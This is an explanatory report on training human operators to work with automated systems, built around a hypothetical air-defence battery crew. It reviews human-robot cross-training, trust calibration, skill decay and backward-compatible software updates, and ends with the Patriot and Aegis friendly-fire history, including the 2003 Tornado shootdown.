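Most of GPT-4.1's failures don't occur in the sergeant's battery. The battery doesn't take corrections, so it can't lose them. As long as its software and settings stay the same, it will treat the same radar track on Friday as it did on Monday, so she can rely on what she has learned about it.

The benefit of a shared view probably carries over. In the puzzles, it let people correct mistakes that they would not have discovered by talking. A display that shows how the battery has classified each object, and which one it is about to fire at, would give the sergeant a similar chance. The problem of outdated plans probably carries over too. If someone enters a protected corridor for airliners into the software and the controllers later move the flights, the sergeant and the battery would both be using the same outdated map.

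*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that when a machine's behaviour is fixed, there is a correct set of expectations for the person to adopt. The main question is then how accurate her expectations are. The battery's behaviour determines whether the sergeant's predictions of what it will do are correct, but not whether she is right about what is in the sky. When the software mistakes a steeply descending aircraft for a missile, she should expect the battery to fire and know that it is wrong. An instructor who rewarded her for agreeing with the battery would be teaching her to let it fire.

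This gives some support to Shneiderman and others who would put the burden on design. If the battery can't adapt to its operator, its designers are the ones who can make her task easier in advance. They can give it fewer rules, show her the evidence before the software's verdict, as Srivastava and colleagues did, and leave out adaptive behaviour that she would have to learn. They are also responsible for the assumptions about her that are built into the software. If operators often need fifteen seconds to decide, the battery will never adjust to this by working with them, so the designers have to find out before they set the limit at ten.

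But even in Srivastava's experiment, good design did not remove the need for practice. People watched instructional videos and completed six practice rounds before they began. Fixed behaviour can also be complex. If engineers froze a trained classifier, it would always give the same answer to the same radar track, but nobody could print its behaviour on a card for the sergeant. She would have to learn it from examples, and the designers would have to find the important ones.

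## What happens when people are trained with machines

A few rounds of practice with a machine can change how people work with it and sometimes improve the results. But the experiments used short, simplified tasks, mostly with university volunteers, so they are better evidence of which kinds of practice look promising than of how long the sergeant should train.

### Switching roles with a robot

In cross-training, teammates learn each other's jobs. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) adapted the method for a team of one person and one robot. They recruited 36 people from MIT to place screws on a workbench for an industrial robot, Abbie, to drill. Some people preferred to place all the screws first, while others wanted each one drilled before they placed the next. The researchers asked each participant's preference, then deliberately started the robot with a different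 method.

For each state of the workbench and each action the robot might take, the robot's model of the task gave the probability of each possible next state. Only the person's choices were uncertain, so these probabilities were in effect predictions of what she would do. The model also included rewards, which were numbers for how good each drilling action was in each state. From the predictions and rewards, the robot calculated a policy, a rule giving the best action in every state.

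Training took place in a virtual workspace and followed a cycle:

1. The robot starts with predictions and rewards chosen by its designers, and calculates a policy.
2. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills according to its policy.
3. The robot updates its predictions according to how often the person made each choice.
4. In the rotation phase, they swap jobs. The person drills, and the robot places screws by drawing at random from its predictions of what she would do.
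5. The robot adds a fixed bonus to the reward for each drilling action she chose, in the state where she chose it.
6. The robot calculates a new policy, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

In step 3, the designers control how quickly new evidence outweighs their starting assumptions by choosing how many earlier observations those assumptions count as. Suppose they choose ten, split equally between placing a screw on the left and on the right. If the person then chooses left three times in a row, the robot's estimate that she will choose left rises from 5 out of 10 to 8 out of 13, or 62%.

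The researchers randomly assigned participants to this method or to a more standard one, in which the person placed screws throughout and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Afterwards, participants chose the drilling action they wanted at each stage of the task. On average, 96% of these choices matched the robot's policy in the cross-trained group, compared with 75% in the other group.

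Nikolaidis and Shah also measured the robot's uncertainty about the person's next move as entropy. For a single state, entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible next state. With base-2 logarithms, two equally likely moves give an entropy of 1, while probabilities of 90% and 10% give about 0.47. The researchers averaged entropy over the states, weighting each state by how often it occurred. Uncertainty fell further with cross-training, but this comparison left out eight people who changed their preferred method partway through.

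Everyone then did the task with the real robot. Among the 20 people who liked to place the next screw while Abbie was drilling, those who had cross-trained moved at the same time as the robot for an average of 5.4 seconds, compared with 3.2 in the other group, and waited for it for 7.2 seconds instead of 10.2. The paper reports a 41% decrease in waiting time, but these averages give 29%. Across all 36 people, the cross-trained group also trusted Abbie more.

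The robot clearly learned more about people by switching roles. It is less clear that the people learned more about the robot, because the researchers asked them which drilling action they preferred, not which one they expected. Someone who does the drilling shows the robot exactly what she wants, while someone who rates an action as bad only rules that action out. The robots in the two groups also used different learning algorithms. Either difference could explain the results even if cross-training did not improve people's mental models.

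*Human-Robot Interactive Planning Using Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2012) and *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015) report similar advantages. Because the researchers overlap, neither paper is independent confirmation. The 2015 paper also discusses using the robot's uncertainty to detect human errors during the work, since a sudden rise could be a sign that an operator is doing something unusual.

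Only part of this would suit the sergeant's battery. According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), the method learns a separate model for each person, so the battery would need one for every operator on the rota. An army also probably wouldn't want a weapon whose firing rules shifted towards the preferences of whoever was on duty. But the sergeant could take the battery's role in a simulator, predict which tracks it would fire at, and compare her predictions with what it did. That would test how well she can predict the battery's behaviour, which the screw experiment did not test.

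### Practising under changing conditions

The screw task had only 27 states, and swapping jobs becomes impractical when teams are large or their members' jobs differ widely. Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017), in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, therefore varied the conditions while each partner kept its own role. Each of 48 people recruited from a university campus worked with a robot to put out fires in a row of five houses. At every step, the partners had ten seconds to agree which fires to tackle. One partner proposed actions for both or announced only its own, and the other could reject a proposal. Wind made the fires spread, and dry conditions made houses burn out sooner.

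For 36 of the participants, both training and testing took place in a simulation. After two practice sessions with the controls, they completed six training rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups:

- One group repeated the same calm conditions six times, with a robot that used a standard algorithm called Q-learning. This algorithm estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring.
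- Another group practised twice each in calm, windy and dry conditions, also with a Q-learning robot. The robot kept a single set of estimates and updated it throughout.
- The remaining group had the same varied practice, but the robot used a new algorithm, AdaPT. It kept separate estimates for each set of conditions and drew on all of them when conditions were new.

All the teams then faced three new fires. The table compares the teams that had varied practice and AdaPT to each of the other groups.

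| Test conditions | Against repeated practice with Q-learning | Against varied practice with Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | No clear difference | AdaPT better |
| Slight wind, very dry | AdaPT better | No clear difference |
| Strong wind, slightly dry | No clear difference | AdaPT better, narrowly |

The last column shows that the robot's algorithm mattered even when the people had the same kind of practice. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that people could not make up for a poor algorithm, which supports those who put the burden on design. The robot also practised far more than its human partner. Before each training round, it worked through 200,000 simulated fires from start to finish in a total of 10 to 50 seconds.

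The comparison with repeated practice does not isolate the effect of varied practice, because those teams differed from the AdaPT teams in both their practice and their robot's algorithm. Comparing the two groups with Q-learning robots would have isolated it, but the researchers report no such test. So the experiment shows that varied practice and AdaPT can work well together, but not that varied practice made the people better at handling surprises. The researchers measured the teams' rewards, how often people accepted the robot's suggestions, and people's opinions of the team, but not mental models.

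The other 12 participants trained in the simulation with AdaPT and then worked with a physical robot. They did slightly better on average in all three tests than the people who stayed in the simulation, although the difference could easily be due to chance. This is encouraging for training crews on simulators, since the training simulation didn't even show a robot. But an experimenter corrected the physical robot's mistakes in recognising speech.

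### Communication and calibrated trust

In both experiments, the machine adapted to the person. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) concentrated instead on what people could learn about a machine's limits and about sharing information with it. Each of the 30 teams had two participants and a confederate of the researchers who played the autonomous agent. The teams operated a simulated drone through a series of missions in which things went wrong.

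Before the missions, each team received one of three kinds of training. In coordination training, the agent demonstrated good information-sharing habits so that participants would pick them up. Trust calibration training emphasised the agent's shortcomings. The remaining teams received control training.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that practising with an agent that communicates well may improve a team's communication and coordination. In their 2024 review *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues report that the coordination training improved performance, especially in teams that were doing badly. In a related conference paper, *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues found that teams with coordination training were more likely to overcome failures in the agent's reasoning, but they say the size of the effect needs more study. Teams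 in all three conditions asked for information equally often, and less often as time went on.

The training about the machine's shortcomings appeared to calibrate people's expectations and maintain their trust. Schmutz and colleagues report that trust in AI teammates tends to fall over time because people overestimate them at first. If the sergeant already knows that the battery misclassifies steep descents, seeing it happen gives her no new reason to doubt how it classifies level flight.

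High trust can still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the battery classifies every object correctly in level flight but incorrectly in a steep descent. The sergeant's trust is calibrated if she relies on it completely for level flight and not at all for steep descents. If she reports the same fairly high trust in both, her average rating might look sensible even though she lets it fire at a descending aircraft. Researchers therefore need to compare what people do with how reliable the machine is in each situation.

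Having a person play the agent lets researchers stage failures, but the results apply to real software only to the extent that the person imitated its limits. People's beliefs about a teammate also matter. Schmutz and colleagues describe a study in which participants blamed an AI teammate for making it harder to develop a shared mental model, although the teammate was actually a person.

### Learning where a machine errs

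To calibrate her trust, the sergeant has to learn when the battery makes mistakes. Bansal and colleagues reported in 2019 that people learn this more easily when the mistakes are simple and consistent.

An error is simple in this sense if it depends on few features of the situation. If the battery goes wrong only when an object descends steeply, the sergeant has two kinds of object to tell apart. If the error depends on a combination of steepness, speed and heading, each with two possible values, she has eight. With ten such features, she has 1,024, and she would probably never see most of them during training, let alone remember what the battery did with each.

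An error is consistent if the same kind of situation always produces it. If the battery misclassifies every steep descent, the sergeant will see the pattern after a few examples. If it misclassifies half of them at random, there is a one in eight chance that it will classify the first three correctly, and she may conclude that steep descents are safe. Even after she learns the true rate, she can't tell whether the battery will misclassify the next one.

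A less accurate machine can therefore be safer. For example, a battery might misclassify 50 of every 1,000 objects, all of them in steep descents. A sergeant who has learned this pattern might catch 45 of those mistakes and miss five. A more accurate battery might misclassify only 30 of every 1,000 objects, but with no pattern she can detect. If she catches six of those mistakes, she misses 24. A manufacturer that compared the batteries without an operator would choose the second, even though more of its mistakes get past her.

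This works only if the operator can recognise the situation herself. A sergeant who knows that steep descents cause trouble needs a display that shows how steeply an object is descending. The Mars-landing experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, described earlier, supports showing people this kind of evidence. The sergeant also needs another way to identify the object, because some steeply descending objects really are missiles.

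### Reading about a machine or practising with it

The sergeant might need weeks to discover the pattern with steep descents herself, but an instructor could tell her about it in a sentence. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared reading about a machine with practising alongside it. Each of their 60 participants flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside another controlled by software that followed programmed rules. Each pair had to identify as many targets and enemy weapons as possible. An aircraft had to fly within a weapon's range to identify it, and the software's aircraft could withstand more damage than the human's.

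The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. One group read a six-page document about the software's rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another played a practice round with the software's aircraft. The control group learned only that the software would help with the search and how to command it. Participants who did not practise with the software played a practice round alone, so everyone had some experience of the game. All participants then played four scored rounds of four minutes each and took a three-question quiz about what the software would do.

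| Preparation | Average score per round | Standard deviation | Quiz score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions only | 1,275 | 236 | 1.50 |
| Six-page document | 1,287 | 140 | 1.85 |
| Practice round with the software | 1,295 | 253 | 1.84 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. But with 20 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only score differences of about 200 points or more, so a useful benefit is still possible. The quiz was also very short. The question the researchers show had two possible answers. If the others did too, guessing would give an average of 1.5, and neither kind of preparation led to an average much higher than that.

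Preparation did change people's tactics. Both prepared groups were quicker to send the sturdier aircraft to identify weapons, which made good use of the difference between the two aircraft. The control group moved towards the same approach in later rounds. People given the document picked up this idea fastest, but many then left all the dangerous work to the software. That reliably earned about 1,300 points but ruled out the bonus for finishing early, because the software couldn't identify every weapon in time alone.

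People who had practised with the software were more willing to let it choose its own targets. Several of the others avoided this mode because they did not understand it and would not risk experimenting during a scored round. The practice group also reported more effort and frustration. Eight of the people who had read the document said they needed a round or two before they could apply it.

Some rules were hard to learn by either method. The software moved to a more crowded quarter of the map only if that quarter had at least seven more unidentified targets than any other. On a quiz question where the difference was six, fewer than half of each group answered correctly. By contrast, about 90% of those who had practised knew whether the aircraft would turn aside for targets on its way to another area. This fits the idea that people learn simple patterns more easily, though the comparison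 uses only one question of each kind. Most participants also thought the software's formulas were too complex to use during the game.

In the two prepared groups, people with experience of AI scored lower on the quiz than those without (1.45 against 2.11). Bowers and colleagues suspect that the experienced participants relied on preconceptions that did not fit this software. A soldier who has served with another battery might make the same kind of mistake.

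Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation. *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar training for Norwegian soldiers who operate a swarm of surveillance drones. Operators would first learn what the swarm can do in simple and complex surroundings, and then how its capabilities change as the surroundings change. Finally, they would plan and carry out simulated missions, choose how closely to direct the drones, and get feedback on their choices. Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues argue that passively receiving instructions is not enough, but their paper proposes an experiment and reports no results.

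### Reviewing what the machine did

Practice teaches people more if they find out afterwards why something went wrong. In a military after-action review, team members go over a mission on their own and then together. They usually sort errors into those of perception, decision and execution. These categories would also be useful for a battery. If it fires at an aircraft by mistake, the radar may have measured the descent wrongly, or the software may have misclassified an accurate measurement, and the sergeant should learn something different from each error.

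*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for reviewing missions with an AI teammate. A person and an AI agent build a house together in the video game Minecraft. Afterwards, the person can replay synchronised videos from both points of view, with the agent's decisions marked on the timeline. She can also ask questions of the language model GPT-4, which has a log of events and a description of how the agent works. For example, if the agent kept chopping wood after she had enough, she could ask which stage of its plan the agent was in.

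Gu and colleagues did not test whether this helps. They outline an experiment in which people would build three houses, some with the tool and some without, while the researchers introduced faults into the agent to see whether people could identify them. They also cite earlier work in which language models explained robots' behaviour clearly but not always accurately. A fluent but wrong explanation would be worse for the sergeant than none, because she might build her mental model on it. Showing her the battery's recorded measurements and classifications directly would be safer.

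*Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* (2023) describes a European project on inspection robots. The users came from varied backgrounds and began with very different ideas of what each robot could do. The researchers judged that scheduled briefings and debriefings were very effective in bringing these ideas closer.

### Training times side by side

The table puts these experiments next to some of the all-human studies described earlier.

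| Study | Training | Participants | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaidis and Shah | Three rounds; no reliable record of the time | 36 people | Match between preferences and the robot's policy, smoothness, trust |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Two practice sessions and six rounds | 48 people | Reward, accepted suggestions, opinions |
| Johnson and colleagues | Training before a series of missions | 30 teams, each with a confederate | Communication, trust |
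| Bowers and colleagues, document | Six pages and a round without the software | 20 people | Score, strategy, quiz on the software |
| Bowers and colleagues, practice | One round with the software | 20 people | Score, strategy, quiz on the software |
| Gorman and colleagues, all-human | At most six practice missions | 26 teams | Performance, including adaptation |
| Beaugé and colleagues, all-human | Six hours | 29 trauma teams | Agreement on duties and communication |
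| Lim and Klein, all-human | Ten weeks mostly together | 71 combat teams | Similarity, accuracy, performance |

Rounds and missions differ in length, so the table doesn't show which method works fastest. Nikolaidis and Shah noticed that switching roles took slightly longer than rating the robot's actions, so some of the benefit of cross-training might have come from the extra time. The times were unreliable, though, because participants often stopped to talk to the experimenters.

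### From an experiment to months of service

A short experiment can show that a kind of practice makes a difference early on, but the difference may not last. In the surveillance game, the groups' strategies had become similar by the last two rounds, after only about eight minutes of scored play. An early advantage can still be worth having, because a crew operating a weapon may make its worst mistake in the first week.

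Short sessions are especially poor at showing how people deal with rare errors. Suppose the battery misclassifies one object in 1,000. A participant who sees 40 objects has a 96% chance of seeing no errors. An operator who sees 50 objects a day for six months will see about nine, or one every three weeks. Researchers can test whether a participant recognises an error by showing her one, but they can't find out in an afternoon whether she would still be looking for errors after three weeks without one.

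The participants also differed from weapon crews. In the surveillance game, 55 of the 60 had at some time played video games for more than five hours a week, which may have helped them master the controls. Soldiers would have more at stake and more training in working under orders. It is hard to say how these differences would change the results.

Researchers can run experiments with soldiers and real weapons. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, describes crews who worked with armed robotic vehicles in live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. The researchers scored the crews' gunnery and measured trust within the teams. But the exercise was meant to assess what such crews could already do, not to compare ways of training them.

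van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, give a reason to expect that weapon crews need more practice than the people in these experiments. They argue that teams may need extensive training if they work together only briefly, because members have little time to adjust to each other during the task. Poor communications can increase the need. A partner who places a screw too early can wait for the robot to catch up, but a sergeant with ten seconds has no such chance. This is a reasonable argument for more training, but it gives no indication of how much more.

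### Whether the benefit is worth the cost

Nikolaidis and Shah, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, and Bowers and colleagues all measured benefits of training but did not compare them with its cost. Nikolaidis and Shah chose a virtual workspace partly because practising with a real robot on an assembly line or in space could be prohibitively expensive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' small test with a physical robot suggests that simulated practice can carry over to real robots, but they did not estimate the savings.

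These experiments don't provide the figures needed to do the calculation for a battery crew. In a hypothetical army with 100 crews of two, each spending 40 hours a year in a simulator with one instructor, the training would take 12,000 staff hours a year. If each crew faced a real emergency once every five years, there would be 20 emergencies a year across the army. If the training reduced the share that crews mishandle from 4% to 2%, it would prevent 0.4 mistakes a year, which is 30,000 staff hours for each mistake prevented. If it reduced the share from 20% to 2%, the figure would be about 3,300 hours.

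An army might well pay either price to avoid shooting down an airliner, but it would also want to know whether a ten-hour course, a better display or a software fix would prevent as many mistakes for less. The trial of different course lengths described earlier could show this if it also compared versions of the equipment.

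## Keeping training current as skills fade, crews change and software is updated

Over several years, keeping crews competent as people forget, leave and get new software can take far more hours than their original course.

### How quickly a team's skill fades

Researchers know much more about skill decay in individuals than in teams. *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2025) found 67 papers on skill decay in individuals published from 2012 to mid-2024, but only three on skill decay in teams.

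They then ran an experiment in which 27 teams of three students responded to a simulated explosion on an oil rig. One student controlled the rig workers, another the helicopters and another the boats. Each team had ten minutes to shut off oil valves and rescue survivors, for up to 600 points. Each student also did the mission alone, controlling all three. Training took five hours over two days, and the students then stayed away for an average of 73 days.

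| Average score | Before training | End of training | First mission after the break | End of a two-hour refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 7 | 279 | 211 | 299 |
| Individuals | 4 | 141 | 86 | 162 |

The teams lost a quarter of their training gains, and the individuals lost 40%. In the two-hour refresher, both regained more than they had lost. Losses grew with the length of the break, by about 0.6 points for each extra day, or 18 points a month.

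The loss also depended on what the students did first on their return. Teams whose members first did a solo mission scored 35 points lower as a team than at the end of training, while teams that went straight into a team mission scored 93 points lower. The solo mission took only ten minutes, but each student had to do all three jobs. This suggests the sergeant should spend a few minutes alone in the simulator before the lieutenant joins her, which is also easier to schedule. But only ten teams went straight into a team mission, and each team kept the order it had used in its original training, so the break may not explain the whole difference.

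These scores measure performance, not mental models. A team can lose points because its members have forgotten the controls, even if they still expect the same things of each other. Arthur and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Cooke and others that come closer to separating the two. The coordination of simulated drone crews declined within ten weeks but soon recovered, and changes in how members interacted explained more of the fall in performance than individual competence did. In another earlier experiment, teams lost only about a tenth of a standard deviation in eight weeks. These results are too few to set a reliable refresher schedule, and none gives a rate at which shared mental models fade.

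Soldiers rarely stop practising altogether. In *Examining Operational Skill Decay*, Holt, Schreiber and colleagues (2011) tested 18 teams of four F-16 pilots at the end of five days in networked simulators, and again after three or six months of normal duty. No outcome measure, such as the number of enemy aircraft stopped, declined significantly. On five measures of how well the pilots managed their distance from the enemy, teams retested after three months did worse but those retested after six did better, a pattern that forgetting would not produce.

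Holt and colleagues strongly suspect that some skills did fade and that their study was too small to detect it. The pilots were also experienced, with an average of 930 hours in the F-16, and they kept practising between the tests. Normal duty would help the sergeant much less, because she watches the screen on every shift but might have to stop a launch only once in five years.

Skills for different parts of a job can also fade at different rates. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation decline four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students' average score on a practical exam fell from 16.3 at one refresher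 to 14.8 at the start of the next, two months later, while their scores on a knowledge exam rose. A commander who tested operators only with a written quiz could miss this kind of decline.

### When a crew member leaves

If the lieutenant gets a new posting, the sergeant can no longer use what she knows about how he behaves, and his replacement knows nothing about her. Some evidence that this matters comes from research on tired pilots. For *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, NASA researchers observed 20 volunteer airline crews in a full-mission simulator. A passage about the study quoted on the blog Isegoria says that the tired crews performed significantly better and made fewer serious errors than the rested ones. Most of the tired crews had just spent three days flying together, while the rested crews generally had not flown together recently. When the researchers reanalysed the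 data, they found that whether a crew had recently flown together mattered far more than fatigue.

The tired crews had also just practised with the aircraft for three days, which may explain some of their advantage. But American airlines have had higher accident rates when the captain and first officer were less familiar with each other, including on their first day flying together.

Changing a crew may hurt performance only briefly, and may also help it. In *Changes in team composition after a break*, Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2006) had crews operate a simulated drone, then brought them back after a break and assigned some people to different teams. Mixing the teams lowered performance briefly, but the mixed teams then worked together better than before. Gorman and colleagues think that new partners disrupted fixed habits and made the teams more flexible. *Team coordination dynamics*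 also reports that mixed drone crews adapted better than intact ones.

These findings support deliberately changing partners during training, where a brief drop in performance does little harm, but not putting two strangers in charge of a battery when it might fire. Bedwell (2019), in *Adaptive Team Performance*, points out that most research on membership changes concerns newcomers. Little is known about what happens when a team loses a member without replacement, or replaces one with an experienced colleague, as a battery crew often would.

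Crews break up quickly even when most operators stay. If a third of operators leave each year at random, the chance that both members of a pair are still there after a year is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%. For a crew of six, it is about 9%. Holt and colleagues required all four pilots in each team to return, without replacements. Seven of the 27 teams could not, although the gap was at most six months.

New teammates can learn some of what they need to know about each other by talking. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) describe the U.S. Army's confirmation briefings, in which subordinates restate the mission, the commander's intent and their own tasks to reveal misunderstandings beforehand. A new lieutenant could tell the sergeant what he would do in each of ten emergencies. The sergeant would learn what he intends to do, but not how quickly he would speak up under pressure.

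### Why a better machine can make a worse team

Suppose the sergeant has learned that the battery mistakes aircraft in steep descents for missiles, so she watches for steep descents. Engineers then install software that makes fewer mistakes overall but misidentifies some aircraft in level flight. Her mental model is still of the old software, so she keeps watching for steep descents and trusts the battery when it misidentifies aircraft in level flight.

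Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed measuring this problem with a compatibility score. Of all the cases the old version got right, it is the share that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose 100 aircraft pass the battery, 80 in level flight and 20 in steep descents. The old software correctly classifies the 80 but misclassifies the other 20 as missiles. The sergeant stops nine out of ten launches at descending aircraft and never intervenes when the aircraft is in level flight. The engineers can choose between two updates, and she hears nothing about either.

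| | Old software | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight, correct out of 80 | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Steep descent, correct out of 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Total correct out of 100 | 80 | 90 | 92 |
| Compatibility with the old software | – | 100% | 90% |
| Aircraft fired at despite the sergeant | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Update B is more accurate than update A, but with it the battery fires at eight aircraft, four times as many as before. All eight are in level flight, where experience has taught the sergeant not to intervene. With update A, her old habits still work and she has fewer mistakes to catch. Update B could become the better choice if she learned to recognise its new mistakes, but aircraft would be at risk while she learned.

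Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with real people. They hired workers through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a game with advice from an AI system called Marvin. Players could raise their scores only by learning when to trust Marvin. According to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter account of the research, compatible updates improved the team's performance, while incompatible ones lowered it even though Marvin had become more accurate. Performance rose as players learned where Marvin erred, levelled off, fell when the update arrived, and then settled again.

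The players could adjust by playing more rounds. An operator who sees a misclassified aircraft once every few weeks would take much longer to notice that the pattern had changed, and might discover it through an accident.

Engineers can't assume that ordinary retraining will avoid the problem. Bansal and colleagues tested machine-learning methods on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that they did not produce compatible updates. Such methods usually try to reduce errors overall, and give no special weight to an error that the old version did not make. The researchers therefore added a further penalty for new errors:

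total penalty = penalty for all errors + λ × penalty for new errors

If λ is zero, this is ordinary retraining. Raising it makes the software more compatible but possibly less accurate, and engineers can try several values to see how much accuracy they would give up. In the example, a high enough λ would give them update A instead of update B.

The score is limited as a safety check because it counts every case equally, so one new error on an airliner lowers it only as much as one on a flock of birds. It also measures only whether the software's answers are right. If an update shortened the time between the warning tone and the launch from ten seconds to six, compatibility could still be 100%, but the sergeant would press the button too late.

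### An invented budget for 20 operators

In an invented example, an army has 20 operators in ten crews of two. Each operator starts with 16 hours of joint training, for a total of 320 hours. Engineers update the software six times a year, and each operator does four more hours of joint training after every update. That adds 20 × 4 × 6, or 480 hours a year. After five years, the operators have trained for 2,720 hours, 88% of them because of updates. These figures leave out instructors, simulators and the cost of covering operators' shifts.

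If a third of the operators leave each year, their replacements need about 107 hours of initial training (a third of 320). On average, between four and five of the remaining operators also lose their partners. If each repeats the 16-hour course with a newcomer, that adds about 71 hours.

If every update is compatible enough for a half-hour briefing to replace the four-hour session, the updates take only 60 hours a year.

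| Hours a year after the initial course | No turnover | A third leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Six updates with four hours of training each | 480 | 658 |
| Six compatible updates with half-hour briefings | 60 | 238 |
| No updates, but a two-hour refresher every two months | 240 | 418 |

The last row is there because skills fade even if the software never changes. Its two-month interval is close to the 73-day break in the oil-rig experiment, after which two hours was enough for teams to recover their skills. The four-hour update sessions probably already refresh some of these skills. An army that replaced those sessions with briefings would save 420 hours, but might need more than half of that time for refreshers.

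Turnover adds 178 hours in every row. Compatible software does not reduce this, because a newcomer has to learn the battery from the beginning and the crew still has to learn to work together. With compatible updates, turnover accounts for three-quarters of the total, so keeping pairs together for longer could then save more hours than further work on the software.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Freezing the battery's behaviour would keep the sergeant's mental model from going out of date. It would also leave the fault with steep descents, which would still matter unless the base closed the airspace or found another way around it. Freezing may still be safer than frequent changes if a weapon's operators know its faults and can work around them. It looks much worse if an enemy learns to exploit a fault or new kinds of aircraft start using the airspace.

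Releasing fewer updates can reduce training time, but it delays corrections. If the engineers combined six updates into two and each still took four hours to teach, training would fall from 480 hours a year to 160. But a combined update contains more changes, and if each took 12 hours to teach, the crew would save no training time and would have spent months with faults that the engineers already knew how to correct.

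The quickest way to prepare operators for an update is to tell them what changed. A ten-minute notice before each update would take 20 operators a total of 20 hours a year. This could be enough for a change with a simple rule, such as a new speed below which the battery never fires. It works less well for a classifier trained on thousands of radar tracks, because the engineers may not know how to describe the change. Telling the sergeant that update B is "more accurate" would be true, but it would encourage her to trust it just when she should be more careful. Bowers and colleagues also found with their surveillance game that some people who have read about a machine still need a round or two of practice before they can apply what they read.

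Engineers can find out what changed by running both versions on the same recorded tracks and listing the aircraft that the two versions classify differently. For update B, the list would contain 28 of the 100 aircraft: the 20 steep descents it now gets right and the eight level flights it now gets wrong. An instructor could then retrain the sergeant only on these differences, beginning with the eight new errors, because her old habits would miss them. If this took an hour instead of four, the yearly total would fall from 480 hours to 120.

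This method can only find errors in situations that the recordings contain. If no recorded aircraft makes a particular kind of turn, a new error in handling that turn won't appear on the list. Drilling only the differences also lets the crew's other skills fade, so they would still need to practise the whole job from time to time. Both members also have to take part. If the lieutenant is on leave when the sergeant learns about update B, he will come back expecting the battery to behave as it did before, and may reassure her about an aircraft that it is about to fire at.

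## What the Patriot and Aegis systems show about operator training

The sergeant and her battery are imaginary, but armed forces have used weapons much like hers since the 1980s. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both can launch interceptors on their own while a crew supervises. Crews of both have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft by mistake. Official inquiries into these accidents have repeatedly criticized training, among other problems.

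### How crew and machine divide the work

In a Patriot battery, an officer and an assistant sit side by side in a truck-mounted control station, each with a radar screen. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. Aegis ships use larger teams, and several officers and enlisted sailors may work on identifying one aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares what the two systems can do by themselves.

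| What the software does | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies what the radar detects | Automatic identification mode | Three sets of rules, which the crew can switch on separately or together |
| Picks out threats for the crew to fire at | Semi-automatic engagement mode | "Auto SM" |
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | "Auto-Special" |

In either system, the crew can instead identify an object manually from its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The ground station or ship sends the signal, and the equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically.

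*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years when he wrote it. He reports that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more objects can be mistaken for a missile.

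When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of an engagement, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. Kahn and colleagues note that by 2002 official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

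### A Tornado on its way home

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent towards an air base in Kuwait.

The battery's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software's criteria were meant to cover such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending jet with no IFF reply could meet them.

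The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They tried IFF and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired, as the rules of engagement allowed in self-defence. American investigators reported no negligence, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

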